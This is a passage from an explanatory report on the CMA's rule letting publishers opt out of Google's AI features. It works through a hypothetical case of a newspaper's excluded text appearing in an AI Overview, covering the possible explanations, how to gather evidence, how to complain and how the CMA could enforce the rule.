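### Opted-out text in an AI Overview

Suppose the Gazette excluded its investigations folder from AI features in November and blocked Google-Extended for the same folder. On 14 December 2026 a reader sends the editor a screenshot of an AI Overview that contains two sentences from the pool investigation, word for word. This could be a breach, but the editor first has to rule out other explanations.

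| What the Gazette finds | Likely explanation | Evidence of a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The Overview links to the excluded page | The control failed | Yes |
| The Overview links to a BBC article quoting the two sentences | Google used the BBC's page | No |
| There is no link, and the Gazette published the article after opting out | Google may have retrieved the page, or found a copy elsewhere | Possibly |
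| There is no link, and the article is older than the opt-out | A model may have learned the text before the opt-out | Not by itself |
| The reader took the screenshot in Dublin | The rule does not cover answers shown in Ireland | No |

The third finding is the hardest to settle because the text may have come from a legally compiled open-source dataset, which the CMA allows, and only Google's records would show whether it did.

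The editor should repeat the search at once, because the answer may change, and save the exact query, the time, the location and any links. A dated record of the Search Console setting would show that the opt-out was in place. The paper can also check its Search Console report on AI features, where an excluded page should receive no impressions. Any impressions from December would be evidence from Google itself that the control had failed. But if Google used the text without linking to the Gazette, the report would probably show nothing.

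The Gazette found this case only because a reader happened to notice it. Google's terms prevent the paper from checking thousands of queries automatically. At the February meeting, one participant similarly said that publishers can't withdraw from inaccurate summaries unless they know the summaries exist. The independent audit would have looked for such failures systematically.

The Gazette can send Google a written complaint about compliance, which Google must include in its next report, but that report isn't due until July 2027. It can also write to the CMA without waiting for Google. The CMA invites publishers to describe their experience by email or through their trade association.

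A complaint through a trade association may be more effective than one from a single publisher. The rule requires "effective controls" but does not say how many failures would make a control ineffective, so Google could argue that one stray Overview among millions is an error, not a breach. Google would find it much harder to dismiss similar screenshots from twenty newspapers in the same week.

The CMA would probably start by asking the Nominated Officer, whom it expects to answer questions about compliance and report problems unprompted. Google might find the fault and fix it within days. If it didn't, the CMA could demand internal records showing which pages Google had retrieved for the answer, or appoint a skilled person to test the control. It could also open a formal investigation. If it opened one on 1 February 2027, its findings would normally be due by about the end of July, and an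 order or a fine could follow.

The Gazette might gain little from this, because the people who read the two sentences in December would not come back to click. The paper could sue for its losses, but damages for a few hundred missed visits would hardly cover a lawyer's fees. Reporting the fault would mainly help to protect the paper's next investigation.

### Supervision since June 2026

On 17 June the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Baroness Keeley, wrote to the CMA that the rule's impact would depend on effective monitoring and enforcement. The CMA's chief executive agreed and offered to update the committee in the autumn. In August the CMA published its short guide for website owners and noted that Google was already introducing parts of the control and some of the new data.

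Google did not have to comply at first, so there was little else to report. On 2 September the CMA's official page for the rule, *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), listed only the June decision and the August guide, with no compliance report or enforcement action. It did not mention a court challenge, though such a page would not necessarily record one. Google or a publisher could have challenged the decision from June onwards.

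By 5 December the main duties had been in force for two days. Publishers can check compliance with one of them immediately by looking in Search Console for the click data that was still missing in late August. If Google hasn't added it, a screenshot would be enough to raise the matter with the CMA.
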